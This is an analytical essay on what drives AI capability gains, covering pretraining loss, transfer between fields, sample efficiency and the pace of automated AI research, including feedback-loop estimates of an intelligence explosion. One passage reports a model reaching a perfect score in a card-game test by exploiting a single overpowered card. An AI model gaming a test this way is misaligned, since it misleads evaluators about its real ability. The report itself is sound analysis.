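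*Loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Someone shows the model the first three words and notes the probability *p* that it gives to "chocolate". Over *n* tokens, the loss is:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later. If two models have the same loss but very different abilities, something after pretraining must have made the difference. The table gives losses and scores on the AECI capability index from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

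| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |

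OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of the effect of better pretraining, since its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its score was 10 points higher. At that rate, the 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would account for less than one point. The rate is uncertain because it comes from only two models, but even if the true rate were five times as high, most of o3's gain would still have come after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain.

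In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found a more even split in a larger sample of 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best scores overall rose by 13.3. About half of the yearly gain (35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than lower loss, which could include distillation and longer reasoning as well as reinforcement learning.

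The index has also risen faster since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Anthropic may have started large-scale reasoning training later, which would explain the delay without assuming that AI coding agents contributed.

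The gains from GPT-4o to o3 also depended on data, but mainly on problems whose answers a program can check, which developers can produce without deploying a model. These gains are therefore good evidence that a laboratory can greatly improve benchmark results with little feedback from customers, but much weaker evidence that it can do the same for jobs that benchmarks don't cover.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

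Pretraining seems to have mattered less for a while and then much more. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining. This doesn't necessarily contradict Patel and Han, because OpenAI could have used better data to reach the same loss with a smaller and cheaper model.

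Pretraining loss then began to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, analyses OpenAI's measurements of 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.078 in six months, nearly three times the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

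METR cannot tell from these figures whether this acceleration came from data. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and Raschka would have liked to see loss plotted against the computing power used for each model. Better text could have caused the acceleration, but so could bigger training runs, new algorithms or AI systems that helped with the research.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI solved its technical problems, applied the improvements it had saved up, and then used computing power it already had. The timing fits, though gw doesn't claim to know that this happened.

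Part of the fall might also come from the way OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase reports concerns that the sample of code was small and that a change in how models split text into tokens affected the scores. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. That would be a narrow effect of data. Ivanov checked for this in the downloadable models and got similar results with code, web pages and other text, which makes the objection less worrying, at least for those models.

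Capability indexes show no matching break. METR suggested a possible reason in a research note of 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Its hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, while loss measures only how well they predict the next one.

### The missing measurement

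No public study isolates the share of past progress that came from deployment data. Patel and Han used public text. The loss figures don't include what the models were trained on, and a capability index combines the effects of everything a developer did. Cursor's comparison of updated and older models isolates the effect of users' reactions, but only for one coding product.

A laboratory could measure the share due to records of real use by adding them to Patel and Han's grid as a third factor. The models trained without those records would need expert-written tasks or simulated practice that cost as much. Otherwise, the experiment would show only that more data helps, without testing whether any of it had to come from customers.

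## Whether skill in some tasks carries over to others

A laboratory would need few records from customers if practice on code and mathematics also made a model better at bookkeeping and shopkeeping. Suppose the economy contains 1,000 kinds of job, and a model needs 10,000 practice tasks to learn each one from scratch. If no skill carries over between jobs, the model needs 10 million tasks. If learning to program leaves only a twentieth of every other job to learn, it needs about half a million. Laboratories usually pay $200 to $2,000 for a task, so the total cost would fall from between $2 billion and $20 billion to between about $100 million and $1 billion. Much of the dispute about economy-wide data therefore depends on how much of each job is left to learn, which nobody has measured for whole jobs.

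### Three meanings of transfer

People use the word "transfer" for three different effects, and each needs its own test.

| What improves | How to detect it |
|---|---|
| Results on new problems in the practised field | Hold back some problems from training, and check that none closely resembles a practised one |
| Results in other fields | Train copies of one model on different fields, then test each copy on fields it has not practised |
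| The speed of learning other fields | Give the original and the trained model the same lessons in a new field, and compare how fast their scores rise |

Transfer within a field does little to settle the dispute, because a model that can handle unfamiliar accounts may still have needed practice at accounting. If skills transferred to other fields, the model would not need data from those fields. If training in some fields only helped the model learn others faster, it would still need some data from every field, but the amount might be small enough to collect in a few weeks.

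Faster learning is easy to confuse with a head start. Suppose a model needs 1,000 lessons to raise its bookkeeping score from 20 to 60. After practice at coding, it starts at 50 and needs only 250 lessons to reach 60. Each point still takes 25 lessons, so the model has a head start but learns no faster. A faster learner might start at 20 and reach 60 in 100 lessons.

### Training on one field and testing on another

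Within mathematics, skill gained through reinforcement learning carries over to new problems. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, with a program checking each answer. Its success rate in real analysis, the theory behind calculus, rose from 23% to 46%, although only 6.7% of that training was in that branch. The model also improved on standard mathematics tests that were not in its training. This improvement came from reinforcement learning, not from an earlier stage in which the model imitated worked examples.

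In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills transfer between fields. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had only been pretrained, on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on competition mathematics, with a program checking the answers, and another on open-ended chat requests, with a second model predicting which answers people would prefer.

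| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| Chat | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

Practice at mathematics raised the code score by 24 points, but chat practice raised it by almost as much, and chatting is unlikely to teach programming. A likelier explanation than transfer is that the model already knew how to program from pretraining, and practice with almost any sensible grader made it use that knowledge better. Most of the gains in mathematics and code came within the first 1,000 prompts, which also suggests that training drew out an existing skill.

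Conversation was different. The benefit of practising elsewhere can be expressed as a share of the benefit of practising the field itself:

transfer share = (score after practising another field − score before) / (score after practising this field − score before)

For mathematics practice and conversation, this ratio is (29.9 − 4.3) / (61.2 − 4.3), or 45%. A model trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers scored only 30.3, so more practice of the same sort barely helped. Another language model judged the conversations, so the scores partly measure how good the answers sound. Even so, the result fits the local claim, because practice on checkable questions closed part of the gap and further practice added little.

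In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, each on 3,000 problems from one of six fields, then tested them on all six. Models got better at mathematics, code and science after training on other fields. They improved much less at logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting a program's output unless they had trained on those tasks directly.

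Zebra puzzles give an extreme example. The solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house and who owns the zebra. Two 7-billion-parameter models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics scored 1 point or less out of 100. Cheng and colleagues' model of the same size, trained on all six fields, scored 39.

Cheng and colleagues suspect that pretraining explains the pattern, because the internet contains far more mathematics and code than zebra puzzles. If they are right, practice in one field mostly helps in other fields that the pretraining data already covers well. This supports Reed, who argues that the internet holds few records of how people do most jobs. However, the fields that needed their own practice gained from only 3,000 problems each. A field may need its own data without needing much of it, so the result is better evidence for the local claim than for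 the rate claim.

Specialising can also harm performance on other tasks. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on harder mathematics problems, it scored 6.3 points higher on one competition test than a model trained on the full range, but 9.2 points lower on the HumanEval coding test. A laboratory that concentrated on the hardest mathematics might therefore get less transfer than one that used a more ordinary mixture.

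*REASONING GYM* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on games and found that it improved by 21.8% on algebra, though it made little progress at the games themselves. The paper suggests that the model learned to handle several constraints at once. It may also have picked up more general habits, such as formatting answers properly, since the training rewarded correct format as well as correct answers.

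All these experiments used small models and short written problems, most with definite answers. Games and algebra are also much more alike than programming and running a restaurant. Microsoft's Echoverse agents worked on tasks closer to office work, but their gains were smaller on live websites than in the environments where they had practiced.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

The leading models are too expensive for outsiders to retrain, so researchers look for signs of transfer in the models' test scores. Epoch AI compared how models ranked on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. For example, two rankings of five models have a correlation of 0.7 if the third-best model in one is first in the other and the top two each drop a place. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for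 benchmarks in different categories, so a model's rank on one benchmark is almost as useful for predicting its rank in other fields as in the same field.

This is what we would see if one general ability lay behind every skill. But we would see much the same thing if there were no transfer at all and companies simply trained their models on everything. Suppose each model's score in a field is the sum of its developer's overall effort *T* and an unrelated amount *e* for that field. If *e* varies equally in every field, the correlation between any two fields is:

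correlation = variance of *T* / (variance of *T* + variance of *e*)

If the variances are 7 and 3, the correlation is 0.7. In this example, practice in one field never helps another. The scores rise together because a company that can afford good training in mathematics can also afford it in law.

Differences in release date further increase the correlation between scores on different tasks. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a comparison of old and new models will show a strong correlation. It would be better to compare models released within the same few months, though these would still come from both rich and poor developers.

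Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the two explanations as a "deep" world and a "contingent" world. In the deep world, developers improve one underlying ability and every score rises as a result. In the contingent world, they have to work on each skill separately, and they do so because customers want many skills. An analysis of the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index found that a single component accounted for about half of the variation between models. A second, much weaker component distinguished models that were good at multi-step computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five models on this component were all versions of Claude.

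Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become equally exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world. The evidence is slight because the component was barely distinguishable from noise, and because a company can focus on one skill even when doing so also improves other skills somewhat.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something so unusual that no developer has trained for it, then checking whether the scores still follow the general pattern. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what developers have trained for. A developer could settle the question more directly by leaving one field out of a large training run and measuring how much the model's score in that field fell.

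### Proteins designed by a general model

Protein design gives some evidence from outside the usual benchmarks. OpenAI had earlier used GPT-4b micro, a model specially trained on proteins. In November 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general GPT-6 models could design proteins using reasoning and ordinary code.

The company Onava made and tested 322 small proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), 35 of them, or 10.9%, attached to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%, but the two figures come from separate trials, so the comparison is rough. Success also depended heavily on the target. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 successes for one target and one for another.

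A combination of models achieved the success rate. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, then specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. In a second experiment, GPT-6 models rewrote parts of existing antibodies. Of 182 new versions of nanobodies (very small antibodies), 70% attached to their target. This task was easier because each design started from a protein that already worked.

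We can't tell how much of this is transfer. GPT-6 did not call specialised biology models to produce its designs, but we don't know how much protein data it saw in training. Biologists have published many protein structures and decades of papers on how proteins work. oaoage also reports OpenAI's warning that memorisation may have affected some of the computer tests. The result shows that a general model can turn published science into designs that sometimes work, which a sceptic about transfer might not have expected. It is weaker evidence that practice at coding taught the model about proteins, and weaker still that skills would carry over to fields like shopkeeping, which have no comparable public record.

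The experiment needed little real-world feedback. The computer screening had not identified which designs would fail, and about nine in ten did, so laboratory tests were necessary. But 322 tests were enough to find 35 proteins that attached. Turning one into a drug would require much more feedback, from much slower tests of stability, biological effect and safety. The experiment therefore supports the rate claim more for drugs than for protein design itself.

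### The million-fold gap

Even without transfer, a model could learn a new field from a small amount of data if it learned as efficiently as a person. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, which appeared in June 2026, Patel estimates that people need close to a million times less data than leading models:

gap = tokens that a model trains on / tokens that a person hears and reads by adulthood

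A person who is awake for 16 hours a day has about 105,000 waking hours by the age of 18. At 2,000 words an hour, that is about 210 million words, which Patel rounds to 200 million tokens. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the person's total. A model would need 200 trillion to reach Patel's headline figure of a million times, which is therefore towards the top of his own range.

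Part of the gap also exists because developers choose to train on extra text to get models that cost less to run. A leading model learns law, medicine and dozens of languages, while a person usually learns one profession and a language or two. Both points suggest that the gap is smaller for a single job than for a whole model, though nobody knows by how much.

A common objection is that people inherit the results of billions of years of evolution, which should count as training data. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at about 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. The genome is actually closer to 0.75 gigabytes, because each of its 3 billion letters carries only two bits. Patel thinks that evolution supplied something more like a good learning method, and that people still do the learning during their lives.

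This is a convincing answer about stored knowledge, but evolution also produced a good learning method, through trial and error on an enormous number of animals in the real world. AI researchers would have to find an equally good method some other way, though only once and not again for every job.

Another objection is that the estimate ignores what people see and touch. Patel accepts that including the senses would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If the total were 100 billion, a model trained on 100 trillion tokens would be only a thousand times less efficient than a person. Patel answers that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so most of this information can't be essential. But blind people still hear and touch things, and deaf people still see them, so their example doesn't show that people could do without all of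 these senses at once.

An accountant who learns new software in a day has had years of education, so perhaps we should compare the accountant with a model after pretraining. Patel thinks the model would still need more teaching and practice. AI companies hire hundreds of experts to teach a pretrained model a single skill, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, but a model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task.

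A commenter in *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), an online discussion of Patel's essay started by the user crescit_eundo, replies that Patel is comparing the wrong kind of learning. A model can pick up a new programming language from a few examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. This is a fair point about short tasks, where a model can be as quick as a person. But the commenter admits that the method is crude and works poorly with long prompts. What the model learns this way also usually disappears when the conversation ends.

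Patel also considers whether bigger models would close the gap. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, roughly 20 times as many as his estimate of 5 trillion parameters for a leading model, and larger models do learn more from the same data. The limits of this can be worked out from a formula in the Chinchilla study of 2022, which relates a model's loss to its number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*:

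loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

Here *E* is a floor, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. If a developer has divided its computing budget between them in the best way, the first of these terms is β/α times the second. An infinitely large model would have no first term at all, so it could reach the same loss with less data:

old *D* / new *D* = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the study's values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this comes to about 8.5, close to the factor of 10 Patel gives. Scaling up today's models could therefore close very little of a gap of thousands. The formula describes one kind of network learning to predict text, so it doesn't limit what a different learning method could do.

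### Learning a job with no records

Reed's objection that efficiency is useless "if the sum of relevant data is 0" applies even to a learner as efficient as a person. But a new employee can usually draw on instructions, similarities to other work, and the results of the first few attempts.

Instructions and experience of similar work can reduce the number of trials a learner needs. Suppose there are 1,000 possible ways of doing a job and only one works. If each trial rules out half of those remaining, the learner needs log₂(1,000), or about 10 trials. If instructions and experience of similar work leave only 8 plausible ways, it needs log₂(8), or 3. In practice, a plain success or failure often rules out less than half, but a customer's explanation of what went wrong can rule out much more.

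One of Reed's own examples shows where this would and wouldn't work. Reed doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several new drone designs would help Ukraine most in its war. A model could still use physics to calculate each drone's range and load, and manuals to estimate how long a factory would take to build it. That might eliminate most of the designs. Somebody would have to fly the others near the front to find out how they cope with enemy jamming, but a few dozen flights might supply much of the missing data.

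Current models are poor at learning from repeated attempts at a task. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex card game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose it because it is fairly obscure, so models were unlikely to have memorised how to play, and because it needs little spatial reasoning. The models could take notes between games, but after 30 games they played no better than at the start and scored far below expert players.

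This result is evidence against expecting today's models to learn a job in an afternoon, but it doesn't support Reed's explanation. The models had relevant data in the rules and 30 games' worth of experience. They lacked the ability to learn from it, which is Patel's diagnosis. A single game is limited evidence about work in general, and at least one model was doing much better by October, when Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts. It did so by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned. Finding that card doesn't show that the model would keep improving with practice once the card was gone.

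### Whether uneven ability will last

AI researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for models that match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others most people find simple. The paper proposes measuring a model's whole profile of strengths and weaknesses. Epoch AI already publishes versions of its capability index for some fields, which show, for example, whether a model is better or worse at mathematics than its overall score would suggest.

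Reed thinks jaggedness comes from the training data and will last longer than people expect. He quotes the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang, who says that developers used to get "bundles of capabilities" each time they built a larger model, but now have to work for each capability.

Patel agrees that current models are narrow and still worse than people at almost everything. But he points out that GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at nearly everything. He also argues that a good learning method can be useful well beyond the problems its inventors had in mind. Developers first built reasoning models to solve school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the same method later proved useful in many other fields. Patel expects that if automated researchers made as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, the resulting system would be general in the way people are.

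Forethought's distinction between trained networks and the methods that train them explains much of this disagreement. The controlled experiments largely support Reed about trained networks, since models gained least in fields that pretraining had covered poorly. The history of reasoning models supports Patel about methods. But developers applied the reasoning method to each new field using data or graders for that field, so its success doesn't show that the next method could work without such data or graders. Forethought also thinks that the first AI systems to match people at AI research will generalise less well than people and need more data.

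Epoch AI found that models which could barely win the card game Slay the Spire a few months earlier now won more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. The improvement could come from better general reasoning or from practice on similar games, and it is hard to tell which from outside. A clearer sign that jaggedness (uneven skill across tasks) was ending would be a model that improved steadily over 30 plays of a game it had never seen.

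Jaggedness could also fade without better learning methods if developers pay to train models in one field after another. Epoch AI doubts that anything in principle prevents training a model on everything. But in the contingent world, developers would have to pay for every percentage point on every benchmark, so progress would continue only while AI companies grew fast enough to afford it.

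## How far automated AI research can go on its own measures

Training a model in one field after another is an expensive way to even out its abilities. A much better learning method would make most of that training unnecessary, but automated researchers would have to find it using measurements they could make in a laboratory. In November 2026 Patel wrote that he now thought they could do this. He expected AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months.

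### Measures that need no customers

Patel lists several proxies for general progress that a laboratory could check by itself. The table adds what each would require and how it might mislead.

| Measure | What the laboratory needs | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on text the model has not seen | A private collection of text | A model's abilities can grow a lot while its loss stays the same |
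| Speed at mastering an unfamiliar video game | A supply of new games | Quick learning in games may not carry over to jobs |
| Working out general relativity from texts written up to 1700 | Old books | The books are few, and they lack later mathematics that Einstein used |
| Open mathematical problems solved | A list of problems and a way to check proofs | It rewards answering questions, not choosing good ones |

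Loss already guides pretraining. Patel chose the other measures because they would still work if developers replaced pretraining with something else. The video game is the most useful measure for the dispute about data because it tests how quickly a model learns rather than what it has already learned. Epoch AI's similar experiment with the card game Earthborne Rangers exposed a weakness that a loss curve would not have shown. But a game stops being unfamiliar once developers train on it, so a laboratory that optimised for this measure would keep needing new games.

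Checkable measures also make experiments easy to repeat. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which 18 models tried to find faster ways to train a small language model. Each run used eight data-centre chips and lasted up to eight days, and none involved customers.

Patel adds that methods invented for one purpose often prove useful elsewhere, as the transformer and reasoning training did. These are good examples, but we remember them because they spread. Researchers have also invented plenty of methods that worked on only one problem. Automated researchers would need tests in several fields to tell the two kinds apart, though far fewer than there are occupations.

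### What the mathematical results show

AI's progress in mathematics did more than anything else to change Patel's mind. In 2024 the best models could barely solve high-school competition problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up" and reach infinite speed. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century for one agent working continuously.

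The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents did not think of the promising plan they carried out, but carrying out such a plan is still a large part of research.

A search on this scale works because wrong attempts use only computing time. In October OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the model had tried about 4,000, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. That rate is excellent for a mathematician with a proof checker, but a restaurant owner whose plans worked 9% of the time would run out of money long before finding a good one.

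The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI systems asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians value a proof mainly for the understanding it brings, whereas an AI company is happy with any change that makes training more efficient, even if nobody can explain it. The company would therefore gain a lot by working through thousands of half-promising ideas, though this would be a dull way to do mathematics.

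As an example, Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Its main ingredient, attention (a way for a network to pick out the relevant parts of a text), already existed. His claim is plausible, but it is much easier to pick the right combination of ideas after one of them has succeeded. A fairer test would count the other combinations that looked just as promising in 2015 and estimate what it would have taken to try them all.

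The mathematical results are strong evidence about fields where a program can discard bad attempts, and AI research is partly such a field. They provide almost no direct evidence about shopkeeping, and Patel doesn't claim otherwise. His argument depends on AI research resembling mathematics closely enough for AI to develop better learning methods, which would then handle fields like shopkeeping.

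### When a result depends on scale

One difference is that a proof stays valid, while an improvement in training may work only for models of a certain size. Automated researchers would want to test most ideas on small models, and some of the most valuable ones hardly help there. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks how much this matters if the supply of computing power is fixed. Many models of an intelligence explosion depend on a ratio:

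*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If *r* is above 1, each round of progress makes the next one faster. If it is below 1, progress slows down.

Davidson works through an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the 2026 methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But part of that gain appeared only because the company had more computing power. With 10^25 operations, the 2026 methods would have produced a model that the 2025 methods could match with 2.5 × 10^25, so the newer methods would have been only 2.5 times as efficient.

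Davidson considers this a small correction. In growth rates it is about 24% (ln 2.5 is 0.92 and ln 3.3 is 1.20), which would reduce an *r* of 1.2 to about 0.9. The correction would therefore matter a great deal if *r* were close to 1, but little if it were 3. AI companies could measure the effect with their own computers, and Davidson asks them to publish the figures.

### Choosing what to measure

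Cindy Wu, replying to Patel on X, argued that he had skipped the hard part, which is defining a score that models can't cheat and then building the data and environments that make it meaningful. This has to happen before researchers can improve the score, and Wu called it "most of the game of making AGI".

Patel answers that good measures already exist, including those in the table. He also says, based on his experiment with Han, that most improvements in data have come from machine-learning researchers, who were not experts in the subjects the data covered.

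His answer about measures is only partly convincing. OpenAI's o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, so anyone who judged it by loss alone would have missed one of the biggest advances of recent years. OpenAI had other tests, but someone had to choose them. His answer about data works for web text but not for the buyout spreadsheets in BankerToolBench, because only bankers knew which mistakes were serious.

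Patel could reply that a laboratory doesn't need to measure a model's skill at banking. If it can measure how quickly a model learns, it can improve that speed, and the model can learn banking later from a little practice. This plan is reasonable, but it relies heavily on a few measures of learning speed, which researchers would be optimising for harder than anyone has before.

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes about them, made a related objection some months earlier in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He points out that AI agents are already good at lowering a model's loss, but there has long been a gap between models that are more accurate on paper and models that people find more productive. Lambert also thinks the best researchers are good at making many ideas work together, which is a different skill from improving one number. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty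 in the later stages of training lies in getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially in doing so without damaging the model's other skills.

A change that lowers the loss may damage other skills. If each such change has an independent 5% chance of damaging each of 30 other skills, the chance that it damages none of them is 0.95^30, or about 21%. Automated researchers could reject harmful changes only if they had tests for the damaged skills. A shortage of feedback from the world could therefore slow AI research itself, because the skills without tests are mostly the ones that Reed worries about.

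Lambert expects AI to become central to AI research, but he also expects the losses to add up and keep progress closer to linear than explosive.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence about the actual pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August to late October, a small METR team studied benchmark scores of unreleased models, training metrics and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

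Estimates vary widely. The table draws on *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The index is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| The index, main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
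| The index, with other assumptions about how hard the tests are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic staff on their own work | About 12 times |

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was the biggest. The pace surprised many forecasters. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

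Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might hold progress back. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no shortage of computing power or data that was slowing progress. This is evidence against the prediction that AI research would have stalled by now for lack of outside data. But METR also warned that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and Reed's argument is about the other tasks. Anthropic could double its pace on the tasks it can grade while progressing no faster than before on the rest.

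### From faster researchers to a runaway loop

A doubling of overall progress implies a much bigger change in the researchers' own productivity. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods, and only the methods have sped up. If methods supplied a share *s* of the earlier growth, then doubling the total means that they must now improve faster by a factor of:

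1 + 1/*s*

For *s* between a half and two thirds, this gives 2.5 to 3, which is Cotra's range. Allowing for some uncertainty about AI's part in it, she uses 2 to 3. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, in the form

rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × experiments)

then improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast with the same experiments takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra arrives at roughly 10. That is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but they reported it by voting with emoji in Slack, and METR treats those polls as very loose evidence. The answer also depends heavily on the formula. With the substitution figure that Epoch AI borrowed from American manufacturing, tripling the rate would take about 26 times as much labour.

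Two narrower measurements point to smaller effects. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares two models on one task, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. Thomas Kwa (2026), also of METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled the researchers' output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

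None of these figures shows that the process will feed itself. The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI, but estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In the simplest version of such a loop, each advance leads to a further advance *g* times as large, and the total is:

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1 / (1 − *g*)

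A feedback loop that sustains itself has a *g* of 1. If *g* is now between 0.1 and 0.2, the feedback adds only 11 to 25% to what people achieve, then dies out. Naam published this estimate six weeks before METR's assessment. METR's doubling should make us less confident that the loop is so weak, but a laboratory that speeds up once and then stays at the new pace has only gained a very good tool. Another doubling would be stronger evidence that the loop can sustain itself.

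The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is sceptical for a reason closer to the dispute about feedback. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February. Narayanan replies that a company can hand tasks to AI without progressing faster. Companies where AI writes nearly all the code ship software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether its users are any better off. Researchers can see at once that they are getting more done, but need years to see whether they worked on the right things, so they may optimise the wrong measure. METR's study partly answers this objection, because it measured the models rather than the staff's workload. But it used benchmarks, where Narayanan would expect improvement to appear first.

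### Research projects without people

If AI is to run the loop alone, it has to find new ideas as well as test them. Epoch AI tried to measure this by giving models the same problem that human researchers had recently solved, as Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. The human solution was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen it. Epoch AI scored them by how much of its benefit they could match:

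share recovered = (result with the model's method − original result) / (result with the human method − original result)

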